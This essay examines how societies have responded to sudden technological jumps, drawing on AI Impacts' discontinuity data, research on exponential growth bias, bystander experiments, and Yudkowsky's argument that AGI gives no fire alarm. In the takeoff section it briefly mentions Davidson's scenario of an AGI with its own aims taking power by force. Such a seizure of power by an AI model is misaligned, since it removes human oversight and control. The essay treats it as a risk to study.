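# How Societies React to Sudden Technological Change, and Whether a Hard AI Takeoff Would Be Recognised in Time

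## What counts as a sudden jump in technology

A sudden technological change is an advance that comes much faster than people expected from the technology's past record. The atomic bomb of 1945 is the standard example. Other examples are Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957, and the steam warships that the American commodore Matthew Perry brought to Japan in 1853. Societies have responded to such changes with parades, panics, new laws and smashed machinery, and sometimes they have taken years to respond at all.

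Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, which they call a hard takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing in 2008 about how fast this would happen, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky expected the faster change, and if he is right, governments and the public might have very little time to notice it and act. How much time they would have depends on which part of the change is sudden.

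### Capability, use and awareness

A capability jump is a large, quick rise in what a technology can do, whether or not anyone besides its makers has noticed or used it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, can take far longer. Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that writing took centuries to spread and printing took decades. Public awareness is separate from both, since people may hear about a machine long before they can use it, or long after it first works.

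The Atlantic telegraph, described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), shows that capability, awareness and use don't always change together. Before 1858, a message between New York and London had to go by ship, which took more than a week even on the fastest vessels. That year a company got a telegraph cable working across the ocean, and it carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. People celebrated in the streets, with a parade on Broadway in New York. The cable failed after about a month. The next working one came in 1866, and most of the delay seems to have come from a lack of support. So capability and awareness both jumped in 1858, but use fell back to nothing within weeks and stayed there for eight years.

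People can also notice a change late. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a future in which the mental abilities of AI systems grow quickly but smoothly, while physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft hardly improves until near the end. Someone inside an AI company would see steady progress, but someone outside who judged by physical technology would see little change at first and then a lot of change at once.

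### Measuring the size of a jump

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace did this work, has tried to measure such jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, expresses the size of a jump as the number of years the old trend would have needed to reach the same point.

Suppose the record on some measure has been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine beats it by 100 units. Dividing 100 by 2 gives 50 years of progress at once. AI Impacts then subtracts the time that has passed since the previous record, so if that record was three years old, the discontinuity is 47 years. In full:

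years of discontinuity = (new record − old record) ÷ yearly rate of progress − years since the old record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does not count a jump as a discontinuity if it only brings a technology back to its earlier trend. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, subtracting the century that passed leaves no progress ahead of the trend.

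Many technologies improve by a percentage each year rather than by a fixed amount, so it is easier to measure their progress in doublings. If a record has been doubling every ten years and a new machine multiplies it by eight, that is three doublings, or thirty years of progress. For steady growth, the time a quantity takes to double (its doubling time) is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, so a quantity that grows by 7% a year doubles in roughly ten years.

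AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it is worth at least 100. It also labels a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke from a well-established trend. Sparse or noisy records produce many apparent jumps that are unsurprising.

The project examined 38 trends. Fifteen of them contained at least one large discontinuity, and there were 39 large ones in all. Only 14 of the 39 were robust, and these came from ten events:

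| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second working Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
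| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

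About a third of the trends studied had a large, robust jump. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, so this share is at best an upper bound on how often technology jumps in general. They also warn that the data probably contain many small errors.

What I find missing from the table is as telling as what is in it.

People's sense that a technology changed everything overnight is weak evidence that its performance jumped. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put the amount of cotton ginned per worker perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, but American cotton production grew as fast before it as after. In the study's two AI trends, neither chess programs from 1984 to 2018 nor AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made image recognition famous, jumped more than ten years ahead of the earlier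 trend.

### How the choice of measure and trend changes the answer

The nuclear figure depends heavily on what one measures. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is about eleven more doublings, or roughly 5,500 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 when it assumes a different shape for the earlier trend.

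The atomic bomb was no clear advance in cost per unit of explosive energy. AI Impacts estimates that one more early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime project over the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests raises the figure to about $111,000. The evidence is weak, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, whether the bomb counts as a sudden jump depends on the measure, because it was thousands of years ahead in energy per kilogram. That measure seems the better guide to why the bomb alarmed governments, because energy per kilogram determined what a single aircraft could destroy.

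The telegraph has the same problem on a smaller scale. The first cable was so slow that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the 2,085-year jump applies only to shorter messages.

The size of a jump depends just as much on the earlier trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts puts it around 400 years ahead of trend if ship size had been growing in a straight line or by a steady percentage. But warship sizes, which the researchers used as a stand-in, fit a hyperbola better. This curve gets steeper and rises towards infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. Neither estimate is obviously wrong, because the hyperbola fitted the past better but predicted the future very badly, since on many measures nobody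 built a larger ship for forty years.

Some jumps come from gradual progress that crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner a few years later, but early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet. Speed and range both improved over the next sixteen years, but aeroplanes did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could fly far enough and were already about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Grace argues that someone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump of 1957 in the same way. It may therefore be possible to foresee a jump in a widely watched measure by tracking one that few people watch.

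Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who have just seen a jump should expect more fast progress rather than wait for progress to slow.

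### Takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to be able to do virtually all cognitive tasks, including the thinking parts of physical jobs such as plumbing. Takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff, or fast takeoff, lasts days to months. A slow takeoff, or soft takeoff, lasts years and has large effects on the world before it ends.

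Writers define the terms for AI takeoff speed differently, which causes much confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions Kokotajlo quotes in a study for AI Impacts, called a takeoff "fast" if it lasted minutes to days and "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries, with "moderate" in between. The glossary at LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, also counts takeoffs lasting months as "hard".

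People who expect a takeoff usually do so because they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement makes the next come sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates this with a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI. A better system might do 5%, then 50%, and an AGI could by definition do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies.

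Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by this test would mean faster world growth than any government has had to manage.

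Kokotajlo checked a general form of the test against estimates of past world output. In this form, every doubling of output must follow an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. The only exceptions he found came before 3000 BC, one of them around the beginnings of farming, and the records for that period are sparse. A takeoff that failed Christiano's test would thus have no clear precedent in the last five thousand years. Failing the test would mean that there had been no full four-year doubling of output to serve as a warning, but the takeoff could still have lasted longer than days or months.

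Output is also a late and indirect sign of what AI can do. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test, because it might remain a small part of the economy until close to the end. For example, an economy might have a constant 1,000 units of ordinary output and 1 unit from AI, with the AI part growing tenfold every year. Total output would be up by only a tenth after two years and roughly double after three, then rise more than fivefold in the fourth, even though AI's growth rate stayed the same.

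Davidson therefore separates the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of their impact, and he thinks either could be faster. Regulation, safety worries and shortages of physical equipment might hold back very capable AI, so that its effects arrive over decades. Or people might adopt more advanced systems faster than earlier ones, so that the impact grows faster than the underlying capabilities. In his extreme case, rules keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until an AGI with its own aims takes power by force, so nobody could see it coming from economic statistics.

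The time horizon measures capability more directly. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people an hour. The figure depends on the choice of tasks and success rate, just as the nuclear figure depends on whether one counts kilograms or dollars.

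Such a measure can be forecast from its doubling time. If a one-hour horizon doubles every six months, it reaches 16 hours after two years and 256 hours, more than six working weeks, after four. The doubling time can itself shrink. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a way to detect that kind of acceleration, but tests it only on simulated data. Growth with a shrinking doubling time can become very fast without any single step that would stand out on a chart. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the horizon would pass every finite length within a year. This is the same kind of curve as the one for Victorian warships. Something would presumably stop the growth, but the curve doesn't show at what point.

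## Why people underestimate accelerating change

A quantity that keeps doubling grows slowly at first, and most people who see the slow start expect the growth to stay slow. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

A quantity with doubling time T follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting amount and t is the time since the start. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every four months. Two years contain six doublings, so it ends at 64. Someone who sees it gain 1 in the first four months, and adds another 1 for every four months after that, will expect 7.

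Suppose this person comes back after two years, sees 64, and makes the same kind of forecast. The quantity will grow by 64 in the next four months, so they add six gains of 64 and forecast 448 for the end of year four. The true figure is 4,096. Both forecasts are about nine times too low because the person assumed each time that the quantity would keep growing by a fixed amount.

The same mistake makes people think they have more time than they do. Suppose a technology has reached a sixteenth of the level at which it would be dangerous, and gained half of that in the last four months. At a constant pace, it would need thirty more such gains to reach the dangerous level, which would take ten years. If it is doubling every four months, it will get there in sixteen months.

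### Experiments with numbers and graphs

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a few years of figures for a growing quantity and asked them to guess a later value by intuition. A typical series in this research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five years later should be about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants in the 1975 study guessed less than half the correct value.

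Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe a simple model that fits these guesses. If a series grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as if the factor were α × e^(βb). α is a general willingness to name large numbers, usually close to 1, and β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at exactly 1 and β at 0.20, a person would expect the series above to take five years to reach 403, when it actually takes one.

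Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers still cite it. It is therefore probably best not to rely on the exact values of β, but many later experiments with different tasks and participants have also found the underestimation.

One of those tasks is saving for retirement. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants in the first experiment expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 7% interest, a single deposit grows about fifteenfold in that time, whereas straight-line growth would give less than fourfold. In 2009, the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found that American households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences between households. That is a correlation, but it suggests that people also make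 this error outside the laboratory and lose money as a result.

People extend straight lines much more accurately than exponential curves. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, and they extended the linear ones accurately and with little bias. Knowing about the tendency to underestimate exponential growth doesn't seem to remove it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found the bias in a highly educated sample whose members were aware of it. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer) found in an experiment with paid participants that people strongly overestimate how accurate their answers are, so those who make this mistake will usually feel no need to check.

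Seeing more data can make people underestimate exponential growth even more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 students in Leiden three, five or seven points from the same stretch of growth. Guesses from three points were about three times as high as guesses from seven. The researchers think people look at the differences between neighbouring points, which are smaller when the points are closer together. However, the students with three points were no more sensitive to the growth rate and just had a stronger feeling that the answer would be large.

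Inverting the series so that it falls instead of rises helps more. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as one that starts at about 25,000 and drops below 1,000 by the fifth year. The best quarter of those who predicted later values got them about right, and the median student took account of more than half of the growth rate. Crime rates can be presented this way, as the average time between crimes instead of the number of crimes. People might likewise judge a technology's progress better from its falling cost than from its rising output, although this experiment did not test that.

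### Whether correcting the error changes opinions

People who misjudge growth may also misjudge how urgently it needs a response. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test this while the growth was happening.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They thought the outbreak had started larger and grown more steadily than it had. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which the researchers connect with President Trump's early remarks about low case numbers.

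In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. This improved their understanding of the growth, and they supported social distancing more than the other participants did (p = 0.019).

In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number of cases fifteen days later. Half of them did this in five steps of three days. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they were also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024).

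It's a little surprising that working in steps helped so much, because in Wagenaar's earlier experiments, people who continued a series one year at a time did no better. They applied the same low growth rate at each step. The difference is probably that Lammers and colleagues gave their participants the doubling time. People can apply a rate they know, but they are bad at working it out from a row of figures or carrying it through several doublings at once.

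The effect on opinions is less secure. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 128 German students in November 2020. These students had recently studied mathematics and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months, yet they made the same error. The half who got help gave estimates 142% higher. They also approved more of limits on social contact (p = 0.037). But the researchers also asked about closing restaurants, requiring masks and moving some teaching out of schools, and found no significant difference on any of them. With four independent questions, the chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test by luck is almost one in five. However, contact limits are the measure closest to the original study's question, which counts in the finding's favour.

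Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the original data and suspect that 10–15% of the American participants did not read the questions properly or clicked at random. Random answers in this task push the average estimate up, so they could have distorted the results. Overall, a short explanation seems to change people's estimates a lot and their opinions somewhat. None of these studies followed people to see whether they later behaved differently.

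People also vastly underestimated the effect of slowing growth when Schonger and Sele asked them what would happen if it fell from a high rate to a low one. In the earlier example, stretching the doubling time from four months to eight would cut the total after two years from 64 to 8. Someone who expects growth to be gradual will see little point in a measure that only slows it. The error was smaller when Schonger and Sele described growth by its doubling time, which may be the simplest improvement anyone has found.

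### Why experts misjudge what is close

Experts can do the arithmetic, but they often misjudge how near a breakthrough in their own field is.

In 1901, after a disappointing summer of glider tests, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wright admitted the mistake in a 1908 speech in Paris and said he had avoided making predictions ever since.

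Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a 1933 speech that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists at the time had to split atoms by bombarding them with particles, which used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of the chain reaction, in which each split atom would set off others.

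Six years later Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". By Szilard's account, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by remote, and he said ten per cent. In December 1942 Fermi ran the first such reaction, in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

Yudkowsky uses the Wright and Fermi cases to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. He thinks that when experts say "fifty years", they are mostly reporting how hard the problem feels with today's tools. That feeling changes little until somebody sees how to solve the problem, and everyone outside the leading group will see it later.

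I find this persuasive as an account of how such statements come about, but the cases are weaker evidence than they look.

Wright was talking at a low moment, and the record is his own recollection seven years later. Fermi's answer was not really a mistake, since things with a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote when it could kill you. More importantly, people remember these stories because the experts turned out to be wrong. Plenty of scientists must have said "fifty years" about things that did take fifty years, or never came, and nobody has counted those predictions.

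Some breakthroughs may also give no sign that they are near. A person throwing a die until it shows a six should always expect to need six more throws, even just before the six comes up. To an observer, the forecast would never change and then would seem to fail badly, although it was sound. If inventions sometimes arrive like this, it is sensible to give some probability to an early date, as Fermi did, and to prepare for it.

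Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who mostly agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Only two answered. One chose Winograd schemas, sentences containing a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. Programs then got 50–60% of them right, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach 80–90% in two years. Programs came close to 70% within months, and by the end of 2019 the best were at about 90%. The researcher may well have been right about the two years, but the limit did not last much longer, and the panel had been talking about decades.

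### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AGI have mostly moved earlier in recent years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models wrote most of the draft, and the researchers directed and checked it.) The review compares two large surveys of AI researchers, from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in the first survey and 2047 in the second. The expected wait therefore fell from 38 years to 24 in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

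The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 48 years earlier than in the previous survey but still 69 years later than their date for every task. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by saying that full automation also requires businesses to use the machines. However, when Grace and colleagues put similar questions to 352 researchers for an earlier survey, they asked only whether someone *could* build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the answers were still 121 years for all occupations and 44 years for all tasks. These answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. The researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for a series of particular jobs, which may have led them to space their answers out. Even if it didn't, it's doubtful that many of them were working from a definite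 model of progress.

Forecasts made by other methods have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on specific tests of ability, such as those on the prediction site Metaculus, fell from around fifty years away to around five. They treat the agreement between surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power as stronger evidence because the methods are independent. I would give that agreement somewhat less weight, since forecasters read one another and all saw the same new products.

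Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should have revised already. Repeated moves towards earlier dates therefore suggest that forecasts for AGI had been too late. But they don't prove it, because a few surprising years could produce the same pattern, and nobody will know whether a forecast of 2047 was too late until AGI arrives or the year passes. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that the field has too few settled forecasts for anyone to check how accurate its forecasters are.

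### Forecasts that came too early

AI researchers have also overestimated the pace of progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The computer Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More recently, some forecasters have moved their predicted dates for AGI later, although the general trend has been towards earlier dates.

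These errors are compatible with exponential growth bias because predicting when AGI will arrive means judging separately how fast AI is improving and how much improvement AGI requires. Simon seems to have erred mainly by underestimating how much improvement was required. His programs did things that people find hard, such as proving theorems, so it was natural to suppose that the things people find easy would follow.

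If growth is exponential, even a large underestimate of the progress needed makes a forecast wrong by surprisingly little time. Suppose AGI requires a thousand times more of some ability than a forecaster thought. That is about ten more doublings, which at four months each would take a little over three years. This is a good reason not to relax just because today's systems look far from AGI, but it holds only if the doubling continues.

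Real growth usually runs into a limit. Schonger and Sele note that a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens out below a ceiling, may describe the long run better. Here is the same doubling quantity with no limit and with a ceiling of 1,000:

| Doubling times passed | No limit | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

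After six doubling times the two curves are only 6% apart. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide that difference, so someone with only the early figures could not tell which curve they were on. By the fifteenth doubling time, one curve is more than thirty times the other.

In the coronavirus experiments, for example, Jäckle and Ettensperger told their students that the United States had about 50,000 confirmed infections on 25 March 2020, twice as many as three days earlier, and asked for the number on 9 April. Doubling every three days gives 1.6 million. The country had fewer than 500,000 confirmed cases by then, presumably in part because people had started to keep apart, so a student who fell well short of the "correct" answer could have been closer to what happened. In this sense the experiments measure whether people can continue a rule, but a good forecaster must also judge how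 long the rule will hold.

### How people reset what counts as normal

People may watch a technology change enormously without ever feeling that anything enormous happened, because they compare the present with what they have recently got used to, and that keeps changing.

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this a shifting baseline. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured the decline from there, so the profession lost sight of how far stocks had fallen overall.

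People's sense of what is normal can also change within a few years. In 2019, Frances Moore and colleagues used more than two billion Twitter posts to study how much Americans talked about unusual temperatures. After a few years of repeated exposure, people stopped remarking on temperatures that would once have seemed strange. Their idea of normal weather seemed to come from roughly the past two to eight years. Judging by the posts, extreme temperatures still made people just as unhappy, even after they stopped remarking on them. Weather is very different from AI, and I don't know of a similar measurement for technology, but it would be odd if people reset their expectations only for weather.

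If a person compares the present with the level m months ago, steady exponential growth with a doubling time of T months always appears as a change by a factor of 2^(m/T). With a doubling time of four months and a baseline one year old, that factor is eight. Every year therefore feels like the year before, even though the total change after ten years is about a billionfold.

Frequent small releases may lead people to underestimate AI progress even more. The students in Leiden made lower forecasts when they saw the same growth in more and smaller steps, and someone who tries each new version of an AI model also sees progress in small steps.

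AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling something AI once a computer can do it. Chess seemed to need real intelligence until Deep Blue won, and afterwards many people decided that it only needed fast calculation. Yudkowsky thinks this reaction is partly justified. The first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so researchers learned much more from Deep Blue about chess than about how close AGI was. He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, which beat a top Go player in 2016, because its methods were more general.

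People can have good reasons to lower their opinion of each achievement as it comes. But they may do this twenty times in a row and never ask what the twenty achievements amount to together.

Shifting baselines hide growth best when it is steady. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, a person comparing the present with a year earlier would see 4,096-fold growth instead of eightfold, and could hardly miss it. Shifting baselines would therefore hide growth in the years before a hard takeoff much better than the takeoff itself.

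## How groups decide that something is an emergency

People who notice that a technology is moving fast still have to decide whether that calls for action, and they rarely decide alone. They look at how others are reacting. When the situation is unclear, a group can do nothing even though every member is uneasy.

### The smoke experiment

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley demonstrated this in a New York experiment, reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while artificial smoke came through a small vent in the wall. If nobody came out to report it, the researchers ended the experiment after six minutes, by which time the smoke made it hard to see.

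Some students sat alone, and 75% of them reported the smoke. Others sat beside two actors, who had instructions to notice the smoke and carry on writing. Only 10% of these students reported it. The rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and went on answering questions.

In the most revealing version, three real participants sat together, with no actors. If each had behaved like the solitary students, the chance that none of them would report the smoke would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. But in five of the eight groups, nobody reported it. Only one of the 24 students reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant.

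With only eight groups, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 76%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The results do suggest that the effect is real. Even if only 53% of solitary students would report smoke in the long run, which is about the lowest rate consistent with the data, about 90% of groups should have reported it if their members had acted independently.

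The students in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. Those on their own typically saw it within five seconds, while the first person in a group to notice it took about twenty. Latané and Darley thought that people sitting with strangers keep their eyes on their own work to avoid seeming to stare.

### Embarrassment and other people's calm

There are two common explanations for why the groups sat still, and they are easy to run together.

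One reason people in a group may not react to a possible emergency is that they are afraid of looking foolish. A student who sees smoke may think there is a fire but stay seated, because running from harmless steam in front of strangers would be humiliating. The other reason is that people take each other's calm as evidence that there is no danger. A student who sees two others writing peacefully concludes that the smoke is probably harmless and sees no need to act.

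Deferring to calm companions is often sensible, since they may know something, but it goes wrong when they are also waiting to see what others do. Each of the three students looks relaxed while waiting, so each sees two relaxed people. Their calm looks like three independent judgements, although none of them has really made one. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately worry but read each other's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

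Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation, that calm works as information. In interviews, the students who had stayed mostly said that they had not taken the smoke for a fire. That fits the explanation but isn't decisive, because someone who wants to avoid a scene has a motive to decide that the smoke is only steam.

In another of their experiments, participants sat in separate rooms and heard, over an intercom, what sounded like a person having a seizure. Everyone who believed they were the only listener went for help, but only 62% did when they believed four others were listening. These participants couldn't see whether anyone else was calm or be seen panicking. Darley and Latané concluded that people also feel less responsible when someone else could act.

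Katja Grace of AI Impacts has suggested that people may also stay because getting up and leaving a group can feel like asking the others to follow, and it is painful when they don't. To tell this apart from fear of looking scared, she proposes imagining that someone announces, "I'm just going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious." This should make leaving harder if the problem is looking fearful, and easier if the problem is seeming to give orders. She guesses, from introspection, that it would make leaving easier.

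Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If people misread each other's calm, it may be enough for one of them to say aloud that they are worried. If they are embarrassed, they need an excuse to act. If everyone assumes the matter is somebody else's job, it would help to give the job to a particular person.

### What later studies of bystanders found

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from experiments with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of people would help when alone, a drop of that size would mean that roughly 35% would help when others were present. The effect is substantial, but much smaller than the fall from 75% to 10% among the students who sat with actors.

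The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues think this is because people recognise a dangerous situation as an emergency faster and more clearly. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants instead of passive actors, and when they were not strangers. These findings fit the idea that people rely on others' reactions mainly when they can't tell what is going on.

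A victim wants to know whether anyone at all will help, and a large crowd might contain one willing person even if each member is reluctant. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied this using security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, which ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. Their definition of helping included calming someone down, standing between the two sides and pulling an aggressor away.

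At least one bystander stepped in during 90.9% of the conflicts. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them did something, so victims usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that someone would step in by about 1.1. At that rate, ten more bystanders would raise a 91% chance of someone stepping in to about 96%.

The cameras covered entertainment and business districts, and PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* mentions that some bystanders may have been drinking. The footage also can't show that larger crowds caused more help. Still, it suggests that the popular picture of the indifferent crowd is wrong, at least for fights.

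This is good news for other dangers only to the extent that they resemble a street fight, which everybody can recognise and one person can often stop. Smoke from a vent is harder to recognise as an emergency. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a new and poorly understood technology is dangerous, and a single worried person usually can't do much about it. The smoke experiment is therefore probably the better guide to how people would react to AI, even though the camera study is larger and more realistic.

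### Yudkowsky's argument that AGI has no fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to explain why he thought people would respond to AGI too late. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. Yet people who stay seated when they see smoke will get up when an alarm rings. If they had stayed because they thought a fire was unlikely, the alarm should be even less likely to make them leave.

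He answered that the alarm makes it socially safe to leave. It creates common knowledge, meaning everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each person can then walk out without worrying that the others will think them a coward.

Yudkowsky then argued that people who put off work on the dangers of AGI are behaving as if such an alarm existed. When they say that AGI is too far away for useful work, they imply that some future event will make it clear to everyone when to begin. He thought no such event would come before AGI itself.

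He argued partly that experts often fail to see breakthroughs coming in their own field, as the Wright brothers and Fermi did. He also pointed out that leading AI researchers had said they would be convinced AGI was close when they could see how to build it with the tools they had, no longer found their own work difficult, and were impressed by a machine's general intelligence in the ways that still seemed magical to them. Researchers at the frontier will always find their work difficult, because they are employed to solve hard problems, and AGI may already exist by the time the other conditions hold.

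People could dispute any lesser achievement, as they did Deep Blue's victory at chess. So there would be warning signs, but people would keep arguing about whether they were warning signs.

To help readers test their own motives, Yudkowsky asked them to imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, but feeling too unsure to act on it. He then asked them to imagine that everyone else believed the same figure and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, their hesitation had little to do with uncertainty about the date.

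Yudkowsky added that institutions which ignore a distant danger are unlikely to handle it well once it is near. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that people would start preparing at once if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years. Yudkowsky thought that a society that could dismiss that news would also say foolish things when the landing was five years away. This is the most speculative step in the argument. Governments have sometimes responded competently to a crisis after years of neglect, and he gave no count of how often they do.

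### Grace's reply

Grace agreed in 2021 that people hold back in company. She doubted that fire alarms cure them of it.

She described a British television rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also sounded. A person alone jumped up to investigate, but people sitting with actors who stayed calm remained in their seats. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a warden's vest told them to go. She also mentioned a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. According to later accounts, some customers had wanted to finish or pay for their meals before leaving.

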